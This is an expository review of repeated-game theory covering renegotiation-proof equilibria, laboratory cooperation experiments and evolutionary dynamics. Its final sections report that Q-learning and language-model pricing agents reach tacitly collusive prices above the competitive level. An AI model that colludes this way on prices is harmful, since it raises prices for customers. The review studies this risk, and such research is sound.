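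Renegotiation limits collusion more when firms compete on price. If a punisher charges enough to earn its usual profit, the other firm can undercut it slightly and take the whole market. Only the competitive outcome with zero profit is weakly renegotiation-proof when firms do not randomise. If the punisher randomises its price, the firms can collude, but each needs almost a third of the profit. However, according to *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (2007), weak renegotiation-proofness eliminates no relevant outcome if firms must choose from a discrete set of prices.

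Farrell and Maskin's advertising example has two firms that can advertise heavily, lightly or "dirtily". A heavy advertiser earns 3 against a light one, which earns 0. A dirty advertiser earns 2 against a heavy one, which loses 2. The harshest useful punishment is therefore a dirty campaign against a firm that has to advertise heavily. This earns the punisher 2, so neither firm can normally get more than 2 of the total 3.

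The last example is a version of stone, paper, scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss or tie is worth 0. Players who randomise equally average 1/3 each. They could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but this is not renegotiation-proof at any discount factor. However player 2 punishes player 1, player 1's best reply earns at least as much as player 2 gets. Player 1's normal payoff must therefore be at least as high as player 2's, and the same argument applies in reverse. All continuations then give both players the same payoff, so none can serve as a punishment.

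The table compares how unequal an efficient outcome can be in these games when the players are very patient.

| Game | Lower-paid player's share of the total, no renegotiation | With weak renegotiation-proofness |
|---|---|---|
| Cournot duopoly | above 0 | above 1/9 |
| Price competition | above 0 | above 0.318 |
| Advertising | above 0 | at least 1/3 |
| Stone, paper, scissors without rewards for ties | above 1/3 | no efficient outcome |

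Evans and Maskin proved in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* that almost every two-player game has an efficient outcome that is weakly renegotiation-proof when the discount factor δ is near 1. The exceptions require certain payoffs to be exactly equal.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, apply the definition to advice. A politician relies on an official who alone has the relevant information and whose aims differ somewhat from the politician's. In an ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium, the official tells the truth and the politician acts on it purely in their own interest, because any lie would lead the politician to ignore all later advice. But ignoring advice hurts both, so after a lie they would agree to start again. The politician therefore cannot get their best payoff or anything close to it. Efficient agreements that survive renegotiation require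 the politician to compromise, for example by hearing the truth and then choosing something between the two sides' preferred actions. In the standard model of biased advice, the politician's best payoff from such agreements falls as the official's bias grows.

### Stronger and rival definitions

Weak renegotiation-proofness compares only continuations of the same equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection therefore satisfies it, even though both players would gain by switching to the penance strategy. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *strongly renegotiation-proof* if, in addition, none of its continuations is worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. In the running example, patient players can then reach only efficient payoffs. The penance equilibrium qualifies because even the penance round is efficient.

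In the Cournot market, strong renegotiation-proofness limits each firm's share to between 1/4 and 3/4. With price competition, no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium exists when δ is close to 1. Punishments must be random, which wastes profit, and for every weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium there is another that is better for both firms. Farrell and Maskin conceded that the strong version may be too strict, since the better equilibrium may itself be one that players would abandon.

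Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the weak definition and strengthened it differently. They allow an agreement to stand if every rival agreement that beats it can also be beaten, possibly through a chain of other agreements that leads back to the original one. Such agreements always exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, at some intermediate discount factors, the only such agreements are cycles.

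In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (1987), David Pearce rejected the comparison within a single equilibrium. He argued that what players find credible must depend on past play, because cooperation in repeated games does too. Suppose players who are due to punish each other under the grim trigger consider starting the same grim trigger afresh. They would face the same temptation after the next defection and would start afresh again, so the new agreement would deter nobody. Pearce's players foresee this, so they switch only to an agreement that they would not later abandon for the same reason. Under his definition, the loss from renegotiation disappears as δ approaches 1.

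Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, assume equal bargaining power. A player can object to a low continuation payoff if some other self-enforcing agreement gives every player more after every history. This can reverse Farrell and Maskin's conclusion about the running example. At δ = 0.9, a player doing penance expects 1.8. If the players instead punished a defection with two rounds of mutual defection, nobody would ever expect less than 1.81. The defector can therefore object to the penance, whereas Farrell and Maskin would reject the mutual punishment because both players want to skip it.

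Theorists disagree about which continuations players may compare when they renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin assume that players will not accept a continuation if the same agreement contains another that is better for both. In Pearce's view, forgiving a defection today changes what each player expects after the next one. Kivinen and Kuzmics report that most theorists accept weak renegotiation-proofness as a minimum requirement but disagree about how to strengthen it. Even that minimum is hard to defend if players can legitimately end up in a continuation that is bad for everyone because of past play.

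Several theories explain how punishment could survive renegotiation. Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim each assumed that the original agreement is a social norm, and that any player can later insist on returning to it. In Asheim's version, if player 1 defects and player 2 agrees to forgive, player 2 can then exploit player 1 and call for a return to the norm. Both players deviated from the norm by not carrying out the punishment, and the norm doesn't punish simultaneous deviations, so player 2 goes unpunished. Player 1 foresees this and prefers the original punishment.

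*Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* instead models the proposals themselves. After each round, one player may get a chance to propose a new plan. The players can deter proposals by punishing whoever makes them, so an equilibrium can include continuations that are worse for both players than some alternative.

Bargaining power matters too, especially if players can pay each other. In the running example, penance lowers the defector's payoff by 2 and raises the punisher's by only 1, compared with cooperating. Both would therefore gain if the defector bought a pardon for any price between 1 and 2. At δ = 0.9, the price must be at least 1.11 to deter defection, and a victim who bargains badly would settle for less. Miller and Watson, who model negotiation and disagreement explicitly, also find that the payoffs players can attain depend critically on their relative bargaining weights.

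### Talking after a defection in the laboratory

The theory makes its sharpest prediction when every available punishment hurts both players. Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested such a case in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, where pairs of students played a two-round pricing game. In the first round, each earned 60 if both chose a high price, but a player who undercut the other with a medium price earned 114 while the other lost 24. The second round had three equilibria, which paid each player 30, 90 or 120.

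Two players who chose high prices throughout earned 180 each. A player who cheated earned 144 if the pair then played the worst equilibrium and 234 if they played the best one. Collusion in the first round is therefore an equilibrium only if cheating leads to the worst ending. Players who can talk between rounds should agree on the best ending whatever has happened, so they should never collude.

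The students played ten of these games without communication, changing partners each time, and by the tenth 86 per cent chose the low price in the first round. Then 64 students could chat freely before each game, and another 76 could also chat between the rounds. When students could chat only beforehand, collusion jumped, declined and then recovered, and 72 per cent chose the high price in the last game. When they could also chat between the rounds, collusion was significantly higher and never declined.

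The players renegotiated as the theory predicts. After one of them had broken an agreement, someone proposed high prices for the second round in 89 per cent of the conversations, and in 64 per cent of those cases both players then chose them. Only 35 per cent of the cheated players did not choose the high price in the second round, compared with 55 per cent when the players could not talk again. Players explicitly threatened to play the worst ending in 14 per cent of conversations when they could talk only beforehand, but in 2 per cent when they could also talk later. In the fifth and sixth games with chat, breaking an agreement raised a player's earnings by an average of 35.

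Cooper and Kühn attribute the high level of collusion to scolding. Of the players who had been cheated, 73 per cent rebuked the cheat. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." A rebuke costs the sender no money, and players can still send one after agreeing to forgo monetary punishment.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Of the 76 students, 56 never received a rebuke, and they broke 2 per cent of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49 per cent of theirs and were no more honest after a rebuke. If rebukes deterred anyone, it was mostly students who never received one, and they may simply have disliked breaking their word.

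Restricting what players can say weakens the effect. In a follow-up where players could send only a fixed type of message about their second-round choice, the chance to renegotiate did not change collusion. In a similar experiment with limited messages, Andersson and Wengström (2010) found that renegotiation reduced cooperation, which is closer to what the theory predicts. People who can talk freely after a defection may waive the financial penalty and still punish the defector in another way.

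## Why players would settle on cooperation, and what people do

Renegotiation narrows the range of possible punishments but does not rule out the worst equilibrium. In the running example, permanent mutual defection is subgame-perfect and weakly renegotiation-proof at every δ. When δ ≥ 1/2, permanent cooperation is also an equilibrium, so the payoffs and the discount factor alone are not enough to predict which of the two a pair of players will reach.

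Jean Tirole, in a 1988 textbook, called the abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches" and described the usual assumption, that players find an efficient one, as one natural way to choose among them. Other theorists have tried to explain how players would reach an efficient equilibrium. Some study what players believe about each other and how those beliefs change with experience. Others ask which strategies would spread in a population if successful ones multiplied.

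### Not knowing the other player's strategy

The critical discount factor of 1/2 applies when each player knows the other is using the grim trigger. Suppose instead that player 1 thinks player 2 uses the grim trigger with probability q and always defects otherwise, and that player 1 chooses between the same two strategies.

- Cooperating in the first round costs player 1 a payoff of 1, whatever player 2 does.
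- If player 2 uses the grim trigger, cooperating earns player 1 an extra 1 in every later round, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) in total.
- If player 2 always defects, both players defect from the second round onwards, so there is no later gain.

The grim trigger is therefore the better choice if qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or

q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

This *threshold belief* is 1 at δ = 1/2, so a player at the critical discount factor should cooperate only if certain that the other player will too. It falls to one half at δ = 2/3, one quarter at δ = 0.8 and one ninth at δ = 0.9. Tit-for-tat has the same threshold because it plays the same way as the grim trigger against both of these opponents.

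The payoff from cooperating while the other player defects affects the threshold belief but not the critical discount factor. If a lone cooperator got −7 instead of 0, the grim trigger would still be an equilibrium for δ ≥ 1/2, but at δ = 3/4 the threshold belief would rise from 1/3 to 0.8.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general rule for such choices in 1988. When two strategies are each the best reply to themselves, one is *risk-dominant* if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to use either. In the running example, the grim trigger is risk-dominant against always defecting when the threshold belief is at most one half, which is the case when δ is at least 2/3. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to use either strategy does better by always defecting.

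Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a threshold of this kind from conditions that a rule for choosing between equilibria should satisfy. They showed that only one rule satisfies them all. Its critical discount factor is always above the standard one, and in the running example it is also 2/3. The rule predicted behaviour well in their own experiment.

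Uncertainty about what the others will do grows with the size of the group. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025) extended the threshold belief to games with many players. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 in the first round and, if everyone else uses the grim trigger, raises it by 1 in each later round. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance that they all use it is at least 1/9. If the player thinks that the others decide independently, each must use it with probability at least 1/3 when there are two others, and at least 0.78 when there are nine.

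### Experiments with a random end

Experimenters create a discount factor in the laboratory by letting chance decide after each round whether the game continues. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978. In their experiment, raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to about 0.9 raised first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. But the participants played against the experimenter, who followed a fixed strategy, and were not paid in proportion to the points they earned.

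Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students play each other for money, with a new partner in every game. In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in public after each round to decide whether the game went on. In the other half, the games had a known length equal to the average length of the games decided by die. The table gives first-round cooperation from the fourth game onwards, when most of the early learning was over.

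| Average or fixed number of rounds | Random end | Known end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 (δ = 1/2) | 31% | 13% |
| 4 (δ = 3/4) | 46% | 35% |

In the fourth round, 35 per cent of players cooperated when the game might continue, compared with 11 per cent when they knew the round was the last. The length of the game alone therefore does not explain the cooperation. Overestimating the length does not explain it either, since 93 per cent of the people asked to estimate how long a game of random length would last gave the correct number or a lower one.

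Dal Bó also compared two sets of payoffs at δ = 1/2. In the first, the critical discount factor was 0.54, and both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds. In the second, it was 0.45, and both cooperated in 19 per cent. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the change, but 19 per cent is far from the efficient outcome. This may be because the threshold belief was high even with the second set of payoffs, where a player would have had to be 87.5 per cent sure of facing the grim trigger for cooperation to be worthwhile.

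### What experience changes

In Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, 266 students each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, changing partners at random. Mutual defection paid 25 points, a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator got 12. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game.

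| δ | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Threshold belief | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | cooperation not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

In the first game, cooperation was barely related to the threshold belief. Over all games, it mostly rose as the threshold fell, although people cooperated slightly more at a threshold of 0.81 than at 0.72. Cooperation ranged from 19 to 85 per cent across the five treatments where it was an equilibrium. The refinements of the previous section cannot explain this range, because cooperation was also renegotiation-proof under most definitions in all five.

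The groups diverged as the students gained experience. Students played about 120 rounds in a session, and Dal Bó and Fréchette compared the games that began in the first ten rounds with those that began in rounds 111 to 120. First-round cooperation fell from 29 to 6 per cent where cooperation was not an equilibrium, and from 31 to 22 per cent where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. First-round cooperation rose from 47 to 71 per cent where cooperation was risk-dominant, although it fell in three of those nine sessions.

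Students were more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though the next partner was usually someone else, and also if their previous game had happened to last a long time. One would expect this from people who are estimating how many cooperators are in the room and how much a cooperative relationship is worth. Because these experiences depend partly on chance, two groups with the same payoffs can end up cooperating at different rates if their beliefs start close to the threshold.

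To predict how play would develop over a longer run, Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 sessions of each treatment. In the simulations, cooperation became almost universal with the most favourable payoffs and δ = 3/4. Where cooperation was not risk-dominant, it fell to about the level of a game played once. At δ = 1/2 with the highest cooperation payoff, it stayed near 40 per cent, with no tendency towards either extreme.

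*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) supports the pattern with pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. In the seventh game, 49 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14 per cent did when it was not. When cooperation was risk-dominant, 56 per cent did, compared with 16 per cent when it was not. Dal Bó and Fréchette also used the pooled data to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found with experienced players. They estimated that, by the fifteenth game, raising the chance of another round from 0.1 to 0.9 would have raised cooperation from 20 to 81 per cent.

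Almost three quarters of these participants were in experiments run by one or both of the two economists, but the main results also hold in the other data. Individual experiments show how much the belief matters. Blonski and colleagues tested payoffs equivalent to the running example with −7 for a lone cooperator, at δ = 3/4. The threshold belief there is 0.8, and very few people cooperated. In another experiment, with δ = 7/8 and a threshold of about 0.05, 86 per cent did.

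The threshold belief is still only a rough guide. Dal Bó and Fréchette found treatments in which cooperation was risk-dominant but most people defected. They also could not tell whether the threshold belief predicts better than the distance between δ and its risk-dominance level, because the two measures nearly coincide for the payoffs used in past experiments.

### The strategies people use

The theory requires people to punish defection, but cooperation rates do not show whether they do. Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish between asking people for their strategies and inferring those strategies from play. Inference is difficult because two players who cooperate throughout never show how they would have treated a defector. Asking has its own difficulty, since people may not think in terms of complete plans until asked for one.

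In their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette inferred statistically that always defecting and tit-for-tat together accounted for 80 per cent of play late in the sessions. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), they asked people directly for their strategies and found that the statistical method recovered them fairly well. The next table gives the shares that chose each of the three most common strategies, with payoffs equivalent to those in the previous table.

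| δ | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 53% | 6% | 5% | 64% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 25% | 36% | 19% | 80% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 47% | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 12% | 35% | 30% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 14% | 17% | 39% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 22% | 6% | 25% | 53% |

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey covers 17 treatments for which researchers had estimated or elicited strategies. In 15 of them, tit-for-tat, always defecting and the grim trigger together made up the majority of strategies. In one treatment, with payoffs equivalent to the running example and δ = 3/4, 40 per cent used tit-for-tat, 30 per cent always defected and 21 per cent used the grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift, which does well in evolutionary simulations, was never common.

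People make cooperation depend on the history, but many use tit-for-tat, whose punishments are not credible when players are patient.

Yves Breitmoser disputes that people follow fixed rules of this kind. In Breitmoser (2013), *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, the typical player is "Semi-Grim", cooperating after mutual cooperation, defecting after mutual defection, and randomising when one player cooperated and the other defected. Such an equilibrium exists above Blonski and colleagues' threshold and is robust to small changes in payoffs and small errors in observation. The estimates depend heavily on the method used. For one treatment of the 2011 experiment, one team estimated that 55 per cent of participants used tit-for-tat, while Breitmoser estimated that 90 per cent were Semi-Grim.

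Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five simple strategies, including the three above, reproduce every choice in 79 per cent of play in games of three rounds or more. This is strong evidence against heavy randomising in general, but weaker evidence against Semi-Grim, because pairs who cooperate throughout or defect throughout also fit Breitmoser's rule. The two accounts differ only after a round in which only one player defected.

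In Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), *Facing the Grim Truth*, participants play against a computer that they know uses the grim trigger, so they face no uncertainty about the other player. The best reply is to cooperate in every round if δ is above the critical value and to defect in every round if it is below. Only 1 to 3 per cent of people did exactly this throughout, and 3 to 8 per cent did it at least 95 per cent of the time. Doubt about the partner therefore cannot be the only reason that people in ordinary experiments depart from the best reply. Part of the reason may be that a poor choice often lowers a player's payoff only slightly. Andres (2026), in *Optimization Incentives, Learning, and Strategy Selection in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas*, registered an experiment that varies the size of this loss while leaving the strategic situation unchanged.

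### Axelrod's tournaments

The evolutionary approach does not require players to calculate. It began with two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in 1980. In the first, 14 entrants, all game theorists, submitted programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 200 rounds. Axelrod published the results, invited entries for a second tournament and received 62. In that tournament the game continued after each round with probability 0.99654, so it lasted 289 rounds on average. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won both tournaments.

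Tit-for-tat cannot score more than its opponent in any single match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won on total score because many different programs cooperated with it for long stretches. Axelrod credited its success to never being the first to defect, retaliating at once and forgiving quickly. In the first tournament, the eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

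A strategy's rank depended on which others had been entered. Axelrod worked out that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. When the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it came 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its delay in retaliating. As Dal Bó and Fréchette point out, a tournament also measures which strategies do well against a particular field, not which ones people choose.

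Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton then asked what would happen if successful strategies multiplied. The table gives the row strategy's average payoff against each column strategy in the running example at δ = 0.9. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

| | Always defect | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
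| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 2.1 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 0.9 | 1.42 | 2 | 2 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

In a population that contains only tit-for-tat players and defectors, tit-for-tat earns more than defection if its share is above 1/9 and less if it is below. This share equals the threshold belief at δ = 0.9 because a player who meets a random member of the population faces tit-for-tat with a probability equal to its share. A few tit-for-tat players among defectors would therefore die out if everyone met at random, but they can spread if they meet each other often enough. They earn 0.9 against defectors and 2 against each other, so they earn more than the defectors' payoff of 1 if more than one in eleven of their meetings is with another tit-for-tat player.

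### Why no strategy is safe

Maynard Smith called a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everybody uses it, any rare newcomer does worse. In *No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1987), Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed that no deterministic strategy is stable when the chance of another round is high enough. This includes tit-for-tat, even though always defecting earns only 1.2 against it at δ = 0.9.

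Their argument adds two kinds of newcomer at once to a population playing tit-for-tat. If tit-for-two-tats is the only newcomer, it earns the same as tit-for-tat, because everybody cooperates. Now suppose mutation also keeps supplying a few suspicious tit-for-tat players, who defect in the first round. Tit-for-tat retaliates, gets stuck in alternating defections with them, and earns 1.42. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against a single defection, so cooperation follows and it earns 1.8. It therefore spreads at tit-for-tat's expense. But a population of tit-for-two-tats can be invaded by a player who defects every other round and so never triggers retaliation. That player earns 2.53, more than the 2 that the residents earn with each other.

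The same trick works against any strategy. A newcomer can behave like the residents as long as it meets only them, but respond differently to something only a third strategy does. If the third strategy turns up often enough, the newcomer gains.

### How errors favour efficiency

*Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives one reason evolution may favour cooperation over defection. If players do not discount the future, use strategies of limited complexity and occasionally make mistakes, an evolutionarily stable strategy that does not randomise must be close to efficient.

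Suppose everyone in a population always defects, and newcomers arrive who cooperate in the first round. If two newcomers meet, they recognise each other by this first move and cooperate from then on. If a newcomer meets a resident, it defects after the first round. The loss from that round doesn't affect its long-run average payoff, so newcomers do as well as residents against residents, and better than residents against newcomers.

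The residents might prevent this by punishing the signal. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore have the newcomer send its signal after the history from which the residents already fare worst, so that no response can leave it any worse off. The players might never reach that history without mistakes, but mistakes sometimes lead them there, which gives the newcomer an actual advantage.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption of infinite patience. At δ = 0.9, the signal reduces the newcomer's payoff against a defector by a tenth. Like the tit-for-tat players above, the newcomer spreads only if enough of its meetings, at least one in eleven, are with its own kind. Other assumptions give different results. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 paper cites a model by Oscar Volij in which always defecting is the only strategy that survives in the long run when players occasionally switch strategies at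 random. In a related model by Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer, cooperation survives only if its payoff is higher than subgame perfection requires.

### Cycles in and out of cooperation

If no strategy is safe, a population may never settle. Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen proved in *In and Out of Equilibrium* (2016) that when the chance of another round is high enough, a population can leave any equilibrium. A new strategy that does exactly as well as the existing one can spread by luck. Once it is common, it gives an advantage to a second new strategy that the original population would have kept out.

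The payoff table above contains a complete cycle.

1. Everyone always defects. Suspicious tit-for-tat earns the same 1, so chance alone decides whether it spreads.
2. Once it makes up more than about 19 per cent of the population, a tit-for-tat player earns more than the average of 1. Tit-for-tat does better than suspicious tit-for-tat against both strategies, so cooperation takes over.
3. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators earn the same 2 and can spread by chance.
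4. Once they make up more than about 44 per cent, a player who always defects earns more than 2, and defection returns.

In García and van Veelen's simulations, populations moved back and forth between equilibria with high and low levels of cooperation. A high δ or a large gain from cooperation does not stop this movement, but it can change how long the population spends in each state. A simulation may therefore end with everyone cooperating only because of when it was stopped.

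### Beliefs or selection

When there are only two strategies, learning from partners and selection for the better strategy both lead towards cooperation if the share of cooperators is above (1 − δ)/δ, and away from it if the share is below. Their predictions differ when new strategies keep arriving. Learning models then predict that a group will settle at a point that depends on its early experience, while García and van Veelen predict that it will not settle.

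Over the time span of an experiment, the evidence favours learning. Cooperation responds to δ, to the payoffs and to the behaviour of earlier partners much as the threshold belief would suggest. The results contradict both models in which even very patient players end up defecting and the assumption that players cooperate whenever cooperation is an equilibrium. In the 2019 experiment, unconditional cooperators were also too rare for defectors to return. They made up no more than 8 per cent of people in any treatment, far below the 44 per cent required at δ = 0.9 in the running example.

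However, an experiment lasts an hour or two, and players don't die or reproduce during it. Cycles that depend on chance drift could take thousands of generations, so we can learn little from these results about animals, customs or firms that come and go over decades. The evidence for the cycles comes from proofs and simulations, and their speed depends on how often new strategies appear, which nobody has measured for human conventions.

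## Learning algorithms and language models in repeated games

The participants in those experiments already had some idea of how other people behave. A learning algorithm starts with none and adjusts its actions to the payoffs it receives. A language model, a program trained to continue text, draws on what people have written, including about the prisoner's dilemma. Firms already use software to set prices, so researchers have tested whether machine players reach the cooperative equilibria that the theory allows, and whether the prospect of punishment keeps them there.

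### Why independent learners drift towards defection

Much of this research uses *Q-learning*. A Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for each action in each situation. The entry estimates the discounted total payoff from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. After each round the program moves the entry it has just used a small step towards

payoff received + δ × highest entry in the new situation.

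It usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries another at random.

Suppose two Q-learners without memory play the running example. Every round looks the same to them, so each learner's table has only two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating whatever the other player does, and neither action changes the state in the next round. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report an earlier proof that cooperation never has the higher value in a stable table in this case.

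Remembering the last round makes cooperation possible, but the learners usually begin by choosing actions at random, and cooperating with a player who acts at random brings no later reward. Both therefore learn to defect in every situation. At δ = 0.9, permanent defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to each. A learner that tries cooperating once gets 0 in that round and 0.9 × 10 = 9 in total, so its estimates still favor defection. To stop defecting, both learners would have to change at about the same time.

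### A way out through self-play

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can escape mutual defection and learn to play win-stay, lose-shift if they share a Q-table, remember the last round and start with optimistic Q-values. The result requires δ to be high enough that one round of punishment deters defection. No δ below 1 is high enough in the running example, but any δ above 2/3 would be if the payoff from mutual defection were 0.5 instead of 1.

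In that version with δ = 0.9, suppose the table starts with 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating after mutual defection, and with 14 for defecting and 13 for cooperating after mutual cooperation. Defecting also has the higher entry after only one player defects, so the players begin by always defecting.

1. Each round of mutual defection pays 0.5, and the entry of 7 falls towards 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Once it drops below 6, both players cooperate after mutual defection.
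2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth only about 12.1 on this path, and its entry falls from 14 to below 13. Both players then cooperate after mutual cooperation too.
3. They now cooperate in every round, and the entry for doing so rises towards 20.

The starting entry of 6 is optimistic because always defecting is worth 5. With a starting entry of 4, the players would never have left mutual defection.

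The players share a table and, in this version of the proof, never explore, so they always act alike and neither defects alone. The table entries that prescribe the punishment for a lone defection therefore keep their initial values, and the equilibrium depends on a threat that the learners never tested. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to learners that explore a little. In their simulations at δ = 0.6, cooperation failed when the learners explored too often. The proof requires self-play, though they cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperate most of the time.

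### Pricing algorithms

Economists worry about the same possibility in markets, where cooperation between sellers raises prices for customers. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which pricing software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies Q-learners that set prices in a simulated market. In the basic version, two programs each choose one of 15 prices, remember both prices from the last round and use δ = 0.95. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Without communicating, the programs reached profits about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When the experimenters forced one program to undercut for a single round, the other cut its price too, and then both prices rose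 again. Calvano and colleagues concluded that a finite punishment and a gradual return to cooperation sustained the high prices, which would make the programs' strategies similar to stick-and-carrot strategies.

Critics soon attributed the high prices to the learning rule instead. A Q-learner updates only the entry for the price it has just charged. If a low price does badly early on, the program rarely tries it again, so its entry may stay too low. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), simulations by John Asker and colleagues suggest that this one-at-a-time updating causes collusion, and there is a proof that updating all the entries together prevents it.

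Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza described a related effect called *spontaneous coupling*. When one program tries a high price, the other does well at whatever price it is charging, so the two estimates rise together even though neither program is reacting to the other.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) compares programs that always faced the same rival with programs whose rivals changed at random. Keeping the same rival raised profits, averaged over training, by 0.27 of the gap between competition and monopoly, and the effect was positive in all twenty paired runs. The rival's prices were hidden in half the runs, and in those without a message channel, no program could react to a price cut. Prices still rose about as much with hidden prices as overall. This comparison was not preregistered, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea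 that high learned prices must rest on punishment.

### What counts as punishment

A firm that cuts its price after being undercut may only be maximizing its profit in that round. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in Calvano and colleagues' market, a firm that cares only about current profit answers a rival's price cut with one 0.29 to 0.44 times as large. Arslan and colleagues found that this response accounts for a third to a half of the apparent punishment after a forced cut. Q-learners in Tran and Yu's experiments responded more strongly than current profit alone would explain, answering a cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the undercutting program lost money.

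A single price cut that loses money is weak evidence of an equilibrium. Forcing a cut from the normal price tests a deviation after only one history, but the one-shot deviation principle requires checking every history, including those in which a price war is already under way.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran a much fuller check on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners. They stopped the learning and examined the final Q-tables.

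- A single undercut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best plan of deviation, which could go on undercutting, raised a program's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In only one pair was neither program able to gain.
- When the experimenters forced a program to raise its price, the rival's price dropped as well, and both then returned to normal.
- In 89 per cent of pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices from every possible starting point. The return to high prices after a cut would therefore have followed any disturbance.
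- Programs from different pairs did not cooperate with each other. Prices fell from 67 per cent of the way between competition and monopoly to 13 per cent.

The response to a price rise is weak evidence by itself, since a trigger strategy may react to any departure from the agreed path. The profitable deviations are stronger evidence, because they mean that the pairs are not even in a Nash equilibrium. The last result also distinguishes these programs from grim-trigger players, since two such players would cooperate at their first meeting wherever they came from. The programs had enough memory for a grim trigger, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could write one by hand into a table of the same size.

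They trained their main group for a fixed time, so they also trained five pairs until the prices were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done. For these pairs, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 per cent. Longer training may bring the programs closer to equilibrium, and the calculation assumes a deviator that knows its rival's table exactly. The high prices are not in dispute, but they persist largely because the programs have stopped trying the deviations that would be profitable.

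### Language models that set prices

Q-learners need long training in the market where they will operate. Language models can set prices from written instructions, which makes them more plausible pricing agents, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reported that such agents also charge more than the competitive price in a simulated two-seller market. Each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which Fish and colleagues interpreted as reward and punishment.

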